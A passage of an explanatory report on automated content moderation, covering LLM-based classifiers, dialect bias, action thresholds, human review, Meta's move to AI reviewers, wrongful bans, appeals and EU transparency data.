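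The model is free, but running it takes far more computing than running a small classifier. If each post needs 900 tokens for the policy, the text and the reasoning, checking a billion posts takes 900 billion tokens. Checking only the 5.9 million posts that a small classifier has flagged takes about 5 billion. OpenAI uses its internal tool this way, with small classifiers that select relevant content first. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16 percent of all the computing for some of its recent launches. A social network's share could be very different, since OpenAI's figure comes from monitoring what models generate in its own products.

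OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can outperform the policy-reading model gpt-oss-safeguard, and it recommends considering one for complex risks where accuracy matters most. Trained classifiers are also faster and cheaper. The policy-reading model suits new or changing harms, nuanced rules, and cases where the platform has few examples or needs an explanation. A platform with years of labelled spam data has little reason to switch for its long-standing spam rule, but the policy-reading model may be its only option for a scam that appeared last week.

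OpenAI says the model's reasoning can include invented content and may refer to rules that are not in the policy. The explanations may still help a reviewer check a decision, but a platform should read even a fluent one before copying it into the statement of reasons it sends to a user.

### Uneven errors across dialects and languages

Average error rates can hide large differences between groups of users. The best-known evidence concerns African American English. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers on widely used collections of labelled tweets. The classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in this dialect. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) found the same tendency with five collections.

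Much of the problem starts with the annotators. Sap and colleagues asked people to label tweets, and those who were told which dialect a tweet was probably in were significantly less likely to call a tweet in African American English offensive. Annotators who don't know a dialect may read a friendly greeting as an insult, and the classifier then learns to associate its words with offensive content. This can happen even when agreement is high, because annotators may share the same misunderstanding. Outsiders may also misread how members of a group use slurs that target them. Similarly, the experts in the Dutch police study reported that estimating age from images was harder across ethnicities.

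A platform can easily overlook such a gap if it doesn't calculate separate figures for each dialect. Suppose that a tenth of the billion posts are in one dialect, and that the false positive rate there is 1 percent instead of 0.5 percent. Speakers of the dialect then receive 18 percent of the wrongful flags. Precision is 8 percent in the dialect and 15 percent elsewhere, but precision for the whole platform falls only to 14 percent.

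A platform may remove too much in a language for which its classifier is poor, as the leaked figures on Arabic posts at Facebook suggest, and it removes too little in a language for which it has no classifier. The consultancy BSR, which Meta commissioned to examine its conduct during the violence in Israel and Gaza in May 2021, found both problems. Meta had wrongly acted on Arabic content more often than on Hebrew content, and it had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but none in Hebrew. After a public controversy over hate speech in Myanmar, Facebook improved its Burmese classifiers. Gorwa and colleagues report that removals that began with an automatic flag then rose by 39 percent in six months, though this increase does not show how many of the removals were correct.

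Laboratory tests probably understate the gap. For *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2025) labelled a random sample of tweets from a single day in eight languages, instead of a collection selected for likely hate speech. Publicly available detection models performed far worse on this sample than on the usual test sets, especially in non-European languages. Because hate speech is rare in a random sample and the models were weaker, precision was so low that even having people check the flagged tweets would have been too expensive.

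Research so far gives only limited support for expecting LLMs to narrow the gap, although they are trained on text in many languages and dialects and do not depend on one set of annotators. *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, by Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos, examines how three LLMs rated the toxicity of text in 60 varieties from ten groups of languages. The ratings were less consistent between dialects than between languages, and least consistent with human ratings. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tests seven systems, including four general-purpose LLMs, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups of people. The systems often disagreed about the same sentence, and by more for some groups than for others. Changing the model may therefore change which users are treated unfairly without making the treatment fairer overall.

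These studies used models from 2024 or earlier, and later ones may well do better. OpenAI's results for gpt-oss-safeguard don't show whether they do, because its multilingual test covered general knowledge, not moderation. On that test, the larger model answered 85 percent of questions correctly in Spanish, 73 percent in Swahili and 60 percent in Yoruba at its highest reasoning setting. A model that understands a language less well will probably also misjudge more posts in it, though how many more is unknown. Sap and colleagues found that people judged more fairly once they knew the dialect. A practical advantage of policy-reading models is that a platform can add similar context and examples to the written policy in minutes. It can then use a few thousand posts labelled by speakers of the dialect to test whether this reduces wrongful flags.

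## Choosing the action, the human review and the appeal

Once software has matched or scored a post, the platform has to choose an action, decide whether a person should review the post first, and give the user a way to appeal. It can label the post, rank it lower, stop it from earning advertising money, hide it from children or from one country, or remove it. It can also block the user from a feature such as live video, suspend them, or ban them permanently. A wrong ban does more harm than a wrong label, because the user may lose photographs, contacts and customers, while people can still read a labelled post. A platform that used the same score threshold for every action would therefore ban too readily or label too rarely.

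### A threshold for each action

The cost comparison for removing possibly illegal posts applies to every other action as well. If *C1* is the cost of a wrongful action and *C2* the cost of a missed violation, a platform should act when the probability of a violation, *p*, taken from a calibrated score, meets this condition:

*p* > *C1* / (*C1* + *C2*)

If a missed violation does four times as much harm as a wrongful action, the platform should act on anything with a probability of violation above 0.2. The threshold rises to 0.95, the one Meta uses for banning advertisers, if a wrongful action does 19 times as much harm as a missed violation.

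Nobody can measure these costs exactly, but staff can work out what ratio their current threshold implies and ask whether they believe it.

When a platform can choose among several actions, it should compare each action with the next milder one, and *C2* should include only the harm that the action would prevent. The costs in this example are made up.

| Action | Cost if wrong | Harm prevented if right | Threshold compared with doing nothing | Threshold compared with the next milder action |
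|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Removal | 6 | 9 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Removal and account ban | 25 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.95 |

Adding a ban to a removal does 19 more units of harm if the platform is mistaken and prevents only 1 more unit if it is right, so the platform should be at least 95 percent sure of a violation before it bans. If it could only ban or do nothing, it would ban once it was 71 percent sure. Without a middle penalty such as removal, a platform can therefore ban more users wrongly and also leave more violations unpunished.

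The extra harm that a ban prevents depends on what the user is likely to do next. If someone is making credible death threats, and a ban would prevent 76 extra units of harm instead of 1, the threshold drops to 0.2. Even then, a temporary suspension while a human reviewer investigates may be enough.

### Which posts a person should review

Platforms commonly divide scores into three bands for automatic action, human review and no action, as TikTok does. The same costs determine the cutoffs between them.

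For removal alone, the table gives costs of 6 for wrongly removing a post and 9 for wrongly leaving it up. A review that costs *R* and always gives the right answer is worthwhile if *R* is less than both the expected cost of leaving the post up, 9*p*, and that of removing it automatically, 6(1 − *p*). People should therefore review posts with *p* between *R*/9 and 1 − *R*/6. This band runs from about 0.03 to 0.95 if *R* is 0.3, and from 0.2 to 0.7 if *R* is 1.8. If *R* is 3.6, the band closes and software decides every case at a threshold of 0.4.

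*R* includes the loss from leaving other posts unreviewed, as well as wages. When a team has too many posts to review, this loss raises the effective value of *R* until the band holds only as many posts as the team can manage. The next table shows what happens when a hypothetical platform cuts its capacity from 90,000 reviews a day to 20,000.

| Probability of a violation | Posts a day | With 90,000 reviews | With 20,000 reviews |
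|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 30,000 | Remove automatically | Remove automatically |
| 0.7 to 0.95 | 10,000 | Review | Remove automatically |
| 0.2 to 0.7 | 20,000 | Review | Review |
| 0.03 to 0.2 | 60,000 | Review | Leave up |

If the average probability is 0.85 in the second row and 0.08 in the last, the smaller team's platform wrongly removes 1,500 more posts a day and leaves up 4,800 more violations, even though the written rule and the classifier are the same.

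Business Today (2025) reported Meta's argument that automating low-risk decisions lets its reviewers concentrate on content that is more likely to break the rules. This is sensible up to a point, but review helps most with posts closest to the threshold and adds little when a post almost certainly breaks a rule. Audience size also matters, so a post with a 0.1 probability of breaking a rule may deserve review before one with a 0.4 probability if a million people are about to see the first post.

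A platform can also act automatically and have a person check soon afterwards. In October 2026, Meta promised Brazil's electoral court that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours (Wallace, 2026, *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings*). The court was examining whether Meta had treated the two candidates equally.

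### Strikes and account bans

A ban should depend on more than one score, because it requires judging whether the account's owner is likely to keep doing harm. The Oversight Board's *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026) explains how Meta approaches this. Meta set up the Board to review its moderation decisions independently, and this was the Board's first case about a permanent ban.

Meta can ban an account after a single violation that it considers egregious, such as posting child sexual exploitation material. For other violations, it may add a strike to the account. The first strike usually brings a warning, and later ones bring increasingly long restrictions. Strikes expire after a year. An account that collects too many strikes loses access permanently, and severe strikes have a separate limit.

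Counting strikes protects users from losing an account over one mistake, but it is harder on people who post a lot. If software wrongly gives a strike to one permitted post in 1,000, someone who publishes 5,000 harmless posts and comments a year will get five strikes on average. One Meta help page puts the threshold for a possible 30-day posting ban at five strikes and another puts it at ten, an inconsistency the Board criticised.

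The case concerned an Instagram account with more than 70,000 followers that had twice posted a picture of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta had restricted the account ten times, but only by blocking its live broadcasts, because Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its content rules. Only users with more than 1,000 followers can broadcast live, and many of them never do. The Board upheld the ban but recommended penalties between a live-video restriction and a ban, such as a period in which the user can read but not post.

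Meta had also been slow to find the threats. It reviewed them only after the journalist complained to employees she knew, and the Board noted that someone without such contacts would have had no recourse.

### Meta's replacement of reviewers with LLMs

In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI for enforcement over "the next few years" and rely less on outside contractors. According to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), the tools are built on LLMs and the contractors have included Accenture. Meta said it would use the systems once they consistently outperformed its existing methods, and that people would still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, including appeals against account bans.

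In Meta's early tests, the AI found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as the company's review teams did, with a mistake rate more than 60 percent lower. It also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. It works in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. Some of the gains came from combining clues. A login from a new place, a changed password and an edited profile each look harmless to a reviewer, but together they suggest that someone has stolen the account.

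The change then happened much faster than the announcement had implied. heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* summarises a Financial Times report from June that LLMs had already taken over half of human review requests. Meta wanted them to handle nine out of ten requests for some kinds of content by the end of 2026. The models had learned partly from reviewers' past decisions on appeals. Meta had used Google's Gemini but had told staff to switch to its own model, Muse Spark.

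The newspaper's sources believed the main motive was to help pay for Meta's investment in AI, which Meta denies. They also complained that the company was moving too fast, that the models blocked or hid harmless posts, and that Meta lacked adequate measures of the models' performance. Meta rejects this as well.

In November, several employees made similar complaints to the Guardian. *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push* (Heer, 2026) quotes the newspaper's description of "skeleton teams", some of which had at times lost half or two-thirds of their staff. According to a fuller account, *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the employees said that the AI struggled with nuance, especially outside English, and often removed content that should have stayed up. One had tried to raise problems with particular moderation teams and found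 that whole teams had gone.

The employees are anonymous, but their accounts are consistent with what the Financial Times heard five months earlier. The Guardian also cited Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, which recorded 210 account takedown incidents on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. These figures are weaker evidence against the LLMs because the group made the count itself and it is unclear how many of the incidents involved AI. Meta said most of the incidents in Brazil followed court orders or electoral rules.

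### Meta's comparison with human reviewers

Meta's main defence is that its newer systems make, on average, 13 percent fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10 percent more violations. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, quotes Meta's November statement, which attributes these figures to "the latest tests". Meta had given the same two figures in June and July. Either later tests produced identical results, or the figures are at least five months old and may describe a model that Meta has since replaced.

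Meta has not published the data behind the comparison. Someone judging the result would need to know:

- how often the human reviewers were wrong. If it was 10 percent of the time, the AI's rate is 8.7 percent, and if it was 30 percent, the AI's rate is 26.1 percent.
- what counts as a mistake. Meta probably means wrongful enforcement, since it reports violations found separately.
- who decided the correct answers, and whether they could see what the AI or the reviewers had chosen.
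- which reviewers took part, and how much time and context they had. A contractor with a few seconds per post is easier to beat than a specialist.
- which languages, countries and rules the tests covered.

The last point could reconcile Meta's figures with the employees' complaints. Suppose that 70 percent of the reviewers' mistakes were in widely spoken languages and 30 percent in less common ones. If the AI made 30 percent fewer mistakes in the first group and 27 percent more in the second, the total would still fall by about 13 percent, even though speakers of the less common languages would be worse off.

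One employee pointed out that automated systems work faster than people, so they can make mistakes on a larger scale. If the error rate per decision falls by 13 percent but the AI makes over 15 percent more decisions, the total number of mistakes rises. Meta's published precision of around 91 percent can't show whether this has happened, because it covers all of the company's removals.

In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, published soon after the March announcement, the Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) welcomed the possible benefits and urged Meta to publish its test results and show how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. If Meta broke the results down by language and rule, outsiders could check both its claim and its employees' complaints.

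### Wrongful bans

Camille Hanson and her husband ran an English-teaching business from Portugal with nearly a million followers on Facebook and Instagram. In March 2026, Meta flagged the accounts for deletion over alleged fraud. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected her appeal and told her she could not ask for another review. *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) relays this and other cases from a New York Times investigation. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

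Such cases prove that Meta bans some people wrongly, but they are poor evidence about its new LLMs. Meta said older tools had banned all five accounts the newspaper raised. The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes an earlier wave of complaints in 2025, and more than 500 users contacted the broadcaster. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of breaking its rules on child sexual exploitation.

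Some of these bans may have begun with a correct classification. Meta deleted the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs the group JuneteenthNY, over alleged child exploitation material after hackers had taken over the accounts. Even if a classifier correctly identifies illegal images in a hacked account, a permanent ban punishes the wrong person. A platform can reduce this risk by checking for signs of a takeover before it bans a long-standing account.

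Other automated systems make mistakes that look the same to users. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of the US protest coalition No Kings for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action. Meta first blamed unusually frequent posting, sharing or commenting. The next day it said its network security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts in bursts, and its automated protections had wrongly taken the account down. The fault seems to have been in security software, so better judgement about the meaning of posts would not have prevented it.

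The total number of wrongful bans is unknown. McConnell, a member of the Oversight Board, writes in *Accounts Pilot Case Upholds Meta's Decision But Shows Critical Improvements Needed* that Meta disables billions of accounts a year, many for legitimate reasons. If one in 1,000 were a mistake, every billion bans would include a million wrongful ones.

### Notices and appeals

Users need to know what happened before they can challenge it. The Board recommends that a notice specify the rule, the penalty and the options for appeal, and disclose any role that automation or a government request played. EU law already requires much of this. Users should still be able to see the reasons and appeal after losing their account, but many systems put the appeal form behind the login.

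Meta closed the accounts of Jasmine Ault, of Toronto, in September 2026. *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (SmarterArticles, 2026), which draws on Canadian news reports, says Meta told her only that her Facebook account "doesn't follow our rules". Within minutes of her appeal, Meta told her that the case was closed and that she could not appeal again. She could reach only AI chatbots, which could not help. Meta's support assistant may well be useful for explaining a rule or tracking an appeal, but an appeal also needs a person or system with the power to reverse the decision.

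Users normally start with an internal appeal. On Meta's platforms, they may then ask the Oversight Board to review a decision about an individual post. The Board can consider only a tiny fraction of disputes, so it is mainly useful for showing how Meta applies its rules and pressing Meta to change them. It cannot yet accept users' appeals against account bans, and it reviewed the Instagram ban only because Meta referred the case.

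People in the EU can also go to a certified out-of-court dispute body. Appeals Centre Europe, which has one of the largest caseloads, covers Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), users can ask it to examine a recent removal or account suspension, or a decision to leave up content that may break the rules. A business like the Hansons' could probably have taken its case there, even after Meta had ruled out another review.

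These bodies cannot force a platform to comply. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported the centre's complaint that platforms had rejected some of its decisions and not responded to others. In most of those cases the violating content stayed online. Results at User Rights, another dispute body, were somewhat better. DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that platforms ended up handling the content as the body thought they should in 64.9 percent of cases overall. That figure includes cases in which the body had agreed with the platform from the start.

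### What overturn rates measure

The overturn rate, the share of appealed decisions that are reversed, varies widely with who decides the appeal and which cases reach them. The table combines figures from the European Commission, the DSA Observatory and Euronews (2026).

| Appeals in the EU | Cases | Decided against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| Platforms' own appeal systems, since the DSA began to apply | 165 million | 30% |
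| Appeals Centre Europe, where it could review the content | About 3,000 | 59% |
| Appeals Centre Europe, reported hate speech that platforms had left up, year to March 2026 | 1,400 | 70% |
| User Rights | All concluded cases | 84.4% |

In the hate speech cases, the centre was most likely to disagree with TikTok, followed by Instagram, Facebook and YouTube. TikTok's users may have brought stronger cases, so this ranking doesn't show that TikTok moderates hate speech worst.

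The centre also made more than 7,000 "default decisions" in cases where it could not review the content. Counting all of these as wins for the user would raise users' win rate from 59 to about 88 percent. Comparing dispute bodies therefore requires checking how each one counts such cases.

None of these percentages is the error rate of moderation as a whole, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose that two platforms each remove a million posts, 5 percent of them wrongly, and that both decide every appeal correctly. Appealing is easy on one platform and difficult on the other, so more people appeal on the first, including many whose posts did break the rules.

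| | Difficult to appeal | Easy to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful removals appealed | 10,000 of 50,000 | 20,000 of 50,000 |
| Correct removals appealed | 9,500 of 950,000 | 95,000 of 950,000 |
| Overturn rate | 51% | 17% |

The second platform corrects twice as many mistakes as the first, yet its overturn rate is a third as high. A platform can also lower its rate by deciding appeals badly. If the second platform wrongly rejected half of the justified appeals, its rate would fall to 9 percent. A platform that automatically rejected every appeal would report a rate of zero.

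The number of reversals is more informative than the percentage. Platforms themselves reversed about 50 million decisions, or 30 percent of 165 million, so many users got something back. To estimate the error rate, however, a platform has to re-examine a random sample of all its decisions, including those that nobody appealed.

### The case for and against human review

Human reviewers are better than automated systems at judging posts whose meaning depends on context, such as a joke between friends or a slur that someone quotes to condemn it. Aswad and colleagues note that AI still struggles with sarcasm, humour and coded language. A reviewer who knows a region may also recognise a threat that contains no threatening word. Reviewers can also notice when a rule produces an absurd result and tell the people who wrote it.

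But human review does not guarantee a correct decision. The BBC describes a former teacher from London, whom it calls Ryan, whose Instagram account Meta banned in May 2025 for alleged child sexual exploitation. The BBC understands that a human moderator checked the case in June and confirmed the violation. At the end of July, Instagram apologised and restored the account, then banned him again hours after the BBC asked about it.

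Reviewers also disagree with each other, as the Dutch police experts did when they classified abuse images independently. More detailed instructions can make reviewers more consistent, but the Oversight Board warns that overly prescriptive instructions lead to "a robotic analysis" that misses signs of harm. Too much discretion, however, lets two reviewers reach different results from the same facts. The Board concluded that Meta's criteria for banning dangerous accounts, which include "user behavior and recent activity", were too open-ended.

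We can use the removal costs from earlier to work out when a fallible reviewer is worth having. Suppose a reviewer misjudges 10 percent of the posts that break the rules and 10 percent of those that don't, and ignores the software's score. For a post with a 0.4 probability of breaking the rules, the expected cost of mistakes is 0.72 with the reviewer and 3.6 without. At 0.9, it is 0.87 with the reviewer and 0.6 if the software removes the post automatically. Reviewers therefore improve uncertain decisions but can make confident ones worse, even before counting their wages.

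LLMs and people also tend to fail in different ways. A tired reviewer makes scattered errors, while a model that misclassifies an expression may remove posts containing it across the whole platform within hours. That can silence a whole group at once, which is particularly dangerous during an election. But a platform that discovers the mistake can correct the instruction and restore all the affected posts together, which it can't do with thousands of unrelated human errors.

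Review also harms some of the people who do it. Bot Mutiny notes that former outsourced moderators in Kenya took legal action involving Meta and described severe mental health problems after reviewing graphic content for as little as $1.50 an hour. Sparing people from watching such material is a benefit even if the software is no more accurate than they are. The case for automation is strongest for repetitive, graphic material with clear rules, because human judgement adds least there and reviewing it does the most harm.

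The case for letting software act without human review is much weaker for permanent bans, political speech and languages in which nobody has tested the model properly. Mistakes in these cases do more harm, and the software's confidence scores are less reliable. Human reviewers need the user's explanation, the account's history and enough time to read both. Otherwise they will mostly confirm the software's decision.

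## Checking and reporting how well a platform moderates

A platform can count what it removed, but it has to estimate what it missed from a random sample of what users post or see. A manager can have staff draw and label the sample, and an auditor can check how they drew it and relabel part of it. Outsiders usually have only the platform's published figures, some of which can look good even when the platform misses most violations.

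### Removals and the share found before a report

Platforms can easily count removals, but the count is hard to interpret. It can rise because users break the rules more often, or because the software finds more violations or makes more mistakes.

Platforms often also publish the share of these items that they found before any user reported them, which Meta calls its proactive rate. If a platform acts on *S* items before a report and *U* items after one, the rate is *S* / (*S* + *U*). The rate leaves out violations that the platform never acts on. In this made-up example, users of each platform post one million violating items.

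| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Removed before any report | 97,000 | 810,000 |
| Removed after a report | 3,000 | 90,000 |
| Never removed | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Proactive rate | 97% | 90% |

Platform A has the better rate but leaves up nine times as many violations. It could raise its rate to 100 percent by ignoring all user reports.

Meta accepts this limitation. In 2021, press reports based on leaked documents suggested that Facebook's technology could not cope with hate speech. Rosen (2021), a Meta vice-president, replied in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* that the proactive rate for hate speech had risen from 23.6 percent to over 97 percent, but that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". Meta still publicises such figures. *5.3 million child exploitation content pieces acted on in India* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that Meta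 acted on 33.2 million items of child sexual exploitation worldwide in the first half of 2026 and detected more than 97 percent of them proactively. Few of these items therefore depended on a user report, but the percentage does not measure how much material Meta missed.

The rate also changes for reasons unrelated to how well the software detects violations. Meta's *Proactive rate* (2023) gives the example of spammers who share 10 million posts with the same malicious link. If the software recognises the link, the rate rises during the attack and falls afterwards. The rate depends on counting rules too. If a user reports a page and a reviewer then finds a violating post on it, Meta counts that post as proactive unless someone reported the post itself. Meta used to count items as proactive if its software detected them first but a user reported them before Meta acted. It now counts them as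 reactive, though Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* describes the effect on the published rates as minor.

### Prevalence from random samples

Prevalence by views measures what a platform missed much more closely. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) explains that staff sample views of content on Facebook and Instagram and label each item as violating or not. Two people may label the same item, with a third settling disagreements. Meta publishes the result as a 95 percent confidence range, such as 0.18 to 0.20 percent.

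Measuring rare violations requires very large samples. To estimate a prevalence of 0.05 percent to within 0.01 percentage points, a platform needs about 190,000 randomly chosen views. Labelling them at 30 seconds each takes about 1,600 hours, and separate estimates for all 24 official EU languages would take 24 times as long. For the rarest violations, Meta publishes only an upper limit on prevalence. If staff check 10,000 random views and find no terrorist propaganda, for example, they can be 95 percent confident only that its prevalence is below about 0.03 percent.

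A platform can reduce the labelling work by sampling risky content more heavily and correcting for this afterwards. Suppose a classifier marks 10,000 of a million views as risky. Staff label 1,000 of these and 1,000 of the other 990,000, and find 300 violations in the first group and one in the second. Each labelled view represents 10 views in the first group and 990 in the second, so the estimate is 3,000 + 990 = 3,990 violating views, or about 0.4 percent. Without the correction, the estimate would be 15 percent. The single violation in the second group contributes about a quarter of the estimate, so that group still needs a reasonably large sample.

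*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a system that measures prevalence every day. An LLM that handles text and images labels a sample of content under a written policy, and the team checks the LLM against items whose correct labels they already know. This makes daily figures affordable, but if the platform removes content with the same model or a similar one, a coded insult that the model misses would stay up and also count as harmless in the prevalence figure. Meta announced in March 2026 that its next reports would use AI to help measure prevalence, and it already uses LLMs for enforcement. An auditor should therefore ask for a sample labelled by people who haven't seen the model's answers.

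Labelling errors have a large effect when violations are rare. If the true prevalence is 0.05 percent and reviewers wrongly mark one harmless view in 2,000 as a violation, the measured prevalence will be about double the true figure. Labelling may also have affected Meta's figures in late 2025, when the reported prevalence of adult nudity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07 percent to 0.09–0.11 percent. Meta attributed the rise to better reviewer training and new review procedures. A quarter earlier, Social Media Today had said it was hard to tell whether similar increases were significant. When a platform changes its method, it should label the same sample with the old and new methods and publish both results.

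Some changes in prevalence are real but have little to do with moderation. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.15–0.16 percent in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.20–0.21 percent in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta attributed the increase to real-world events. A platform with peaceful users can also have low prevalence with little moderation. Meta's measurement excludes abuse in private conversations.

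Even a careful audit doesn't settle which measurement method is best. Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls* (2022) covers the company's controls and the calculation of its figures at the end of 2021. In a letter included in the report, the auditor warned that "different but acceptable measurement techniques can result in materially different measurements".

### Precision and time to action

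To estimate precision, a platform labels a random sample of the items it acted on. This takes fewer labels than measuring prevalence because mistakes are much more common among removals than violations are among views. But the sample includes nothing the platform left up, so precision does not measure missed violations.

A single precision figure for a whole platform mostly reflects how accurately it removes spam. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of items of spam a quarter, but fewer than 10 million for violence and incitement. Suppose a platform removes 300 million items of spam with 92 percent precision and 10 million violent threats with 60 percent precision. Its overall precision is 91 percent, even though four in ten removals for threats are wrong. Meta measures precision separately for different policies to estimate its total number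 of mistakes, so it could publish more detailed figures than the two averages in its latest report.

Time to action matters mainly because people can see harmful content before the platform acts. Facebook argued in *Hard Questions* (2018) that hate speech seen a million times in 10 minutes is far worse than hate speech seen 10 times in 30 minutes. Views before removal are therefore usually a more useful measure than hours before removal.

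Average removal times can also mislead, because they include only violations that the platform eventually found. If a new classifier removes thousands of three-year-old posts, the platform's average gets much worse although its service has improved. A platform that never checks old posts avoids this increase. The average also depends on whether time is counted from posting or from a report, since a post removed an hour after a report may already have been up for a month.

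### Meta's 0.1 percent

In December 2025, Meta said that users had produced "hundreds of billions" of pieces of content on Facebook and Instagram in the third quarter. It said it had removed less than 1 percent of this content, and less than 0.1 percent incorrectly.

If the total was 300 billion, the statement allows for up to 300 million wrongful removals (0.1 percent) in three months, or more than 3 million a day. The statement does not show what share of the removals were wrong, because that depends on how many items Meta removed. The table shows three possibilities, each assuming 300 million wrongful removals.

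| Items removed | Wrongful removals | Share of removals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion (1% of all content) | 300 million | 10% |
| 600 million (0.2%) | 300 million | 50% |
| 300 million (0.1%) | 300 million | 100% |

A platform that removed very little content, all of it wrongly, could therefore make the same claim. Meta's precision figures for the same quarter show that about one removal in 10 was wrong. The 0.1 percent is probably that error rate applied to the 1 percent, in which case it adds nothing to the precision figures.

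Meta also published estimates of its mistakes, which Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives as more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Together that is about 53 million, or 570,000 a day, which is less than a fifth of the ceiling set by the 0.1 percent statement but still a lot of wrongful removals. Combined with the precision figures (over 90 percent on Facebook and over 87 percent on Instagram), these estimates imply that Meta removed at least 490 million items, or roughly 0.16 percent of the assumed 300 billion.

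The percentage sounds small because it includes posts that no filter would flag, such as birthday greetings and holiday photos. People who post about war, sexuality or drugs probably face a much higher risk than average.

A quarterly average can also hide a short failure. Meta later disclosed that a bug had more than doubled its false positives for "a very brief period" in the last quarter of 2025. If mistakes doubled from 570,000 a day for three days, Meta would wrongly remove an extra 1.7 million items, but the quarterly total of mistakes would rise by only about 3 percent.

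### The EU's database of moderation decisions

Besides the platforms' own reports, outsiders can use the public database of statements of reasons, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. The copies of statements that platforms send to it contain no personal data. These are the database's main fields.

| Field | What the platform enters |
|---|---|
| Restriction | Limits on visibility, payments, the account or the service |
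| Ground | Illegal, or against the platform's terms |
| Category | A type of violation from a fixed list, such as scams and fraud |
| Content type | Text, image, video, audio, product, app, synthetic media or other |
| Source | The platform's own initiative or a notice |
| Automated detection | Yes or no |
| Automated decision | Fully, partially or not automated |
| Dates | When the user created the content and when the restriction began |
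| Territory | The countries where the restriction applies |

Platforms report their moderation decisions to the EU's Digital Services Act Transparency Database. In *Automated Transparency*, Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues (2024) counted 33 fields in the database in January 2024. Only eight were always mandatory, and 11 were mandatory in some circumstances. The content's language was optional. The database doesn't contain the content or a link to it, so an outsider can count decisions but can't check whether any was right.

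A page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database*, saved in early September 2026, shows a total of 3,804,771,378 statements from 367 platforms in the previous 180 days, or about 245 a second. Platforms described 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated.

The 43 percent is a poor guide to how social networks moderate speech, because most of these decisions probably have little to do with public debate. In the database's first 100 days, Google Shopping alone submitted more than a billion statements, or 67.8 percent of the total. Kaushal and colleagues examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023 and found that 52.2 percent came from Google Shopping and 10.8 percent from Amazon. The shares may have changed since then, but prohibited products and consumer information were still the second and third most common types of violation in September 2026.

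### What the studies found

Three large studies have examined the same eight services: Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2025), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, analysed all 353 million statements that these services submitted to the database in its first 100 days, and compared them with the services' own reports. TikTok described 92 percent of its decisions as fully automated, while X described none as such. X also classified nearly all the content it restricted as synthetic media, and reported making every restriction on the day the user created the content. It seems unlikely that people could have worked that fast without software.

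Facebook and Instagram also marked no decisions as fully automated in the database. Yet in its own reports, Meta said it had automatically removed 46.7 million items from Facebook and 75.1 million from Instagram between late April and September 2023, or 94 and 98 percent of removals, respectively. The database and the reports are consistent only if "partially automated" in the database includes decisions that Meta's reports count as automatic.

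*Trading nuance for scale?* (Papaevangelou and Votta, 2025) covered 439 million statements from the database's first four months. Platforms had applied 99 percent of the decisions throughout the EU and the European Economic Area, and only TikTok, YouTube and X reported any restrictions specific to a territory. Automated decisions were generally faster than manual ones and more likely to apply across the whole area. Platforms tend to automate the easy cases and leave people to deal with disputed posts and national laws, so the difference in speed doesn't prove that automation made moderation faster. The database also couldn't show whether software was replacing people mostly in widely spoken languages, because platforms don't have to report the language.

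The first 100 days fall within the four months, so the two studies don't independently confirm each other. Both also rely on what the platforms chose to enter.

The third study, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026), tested whether standard reporting had solved these problems. It compared 630 million statements from the second half of 2025 with the first reports in the EU's common format. Both sources should include every action that a platform took on its own initiative under its terms, so the totals should match.

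| Own-initiative actions under the platform's terms | In the database | In the platform's report |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.9 million | 171.8 million |
| Instagram | 53.1 million | 55.9 million |
| Pinterest | 168.6 million | 184.3 million |
| TikTok | 169.2 million | 258.7 million |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.17 million | 30.0 million |
| Snapchat | 0.69 million | 19.8 million |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 million | 4.0 million |
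| X | None | 20.9 million |

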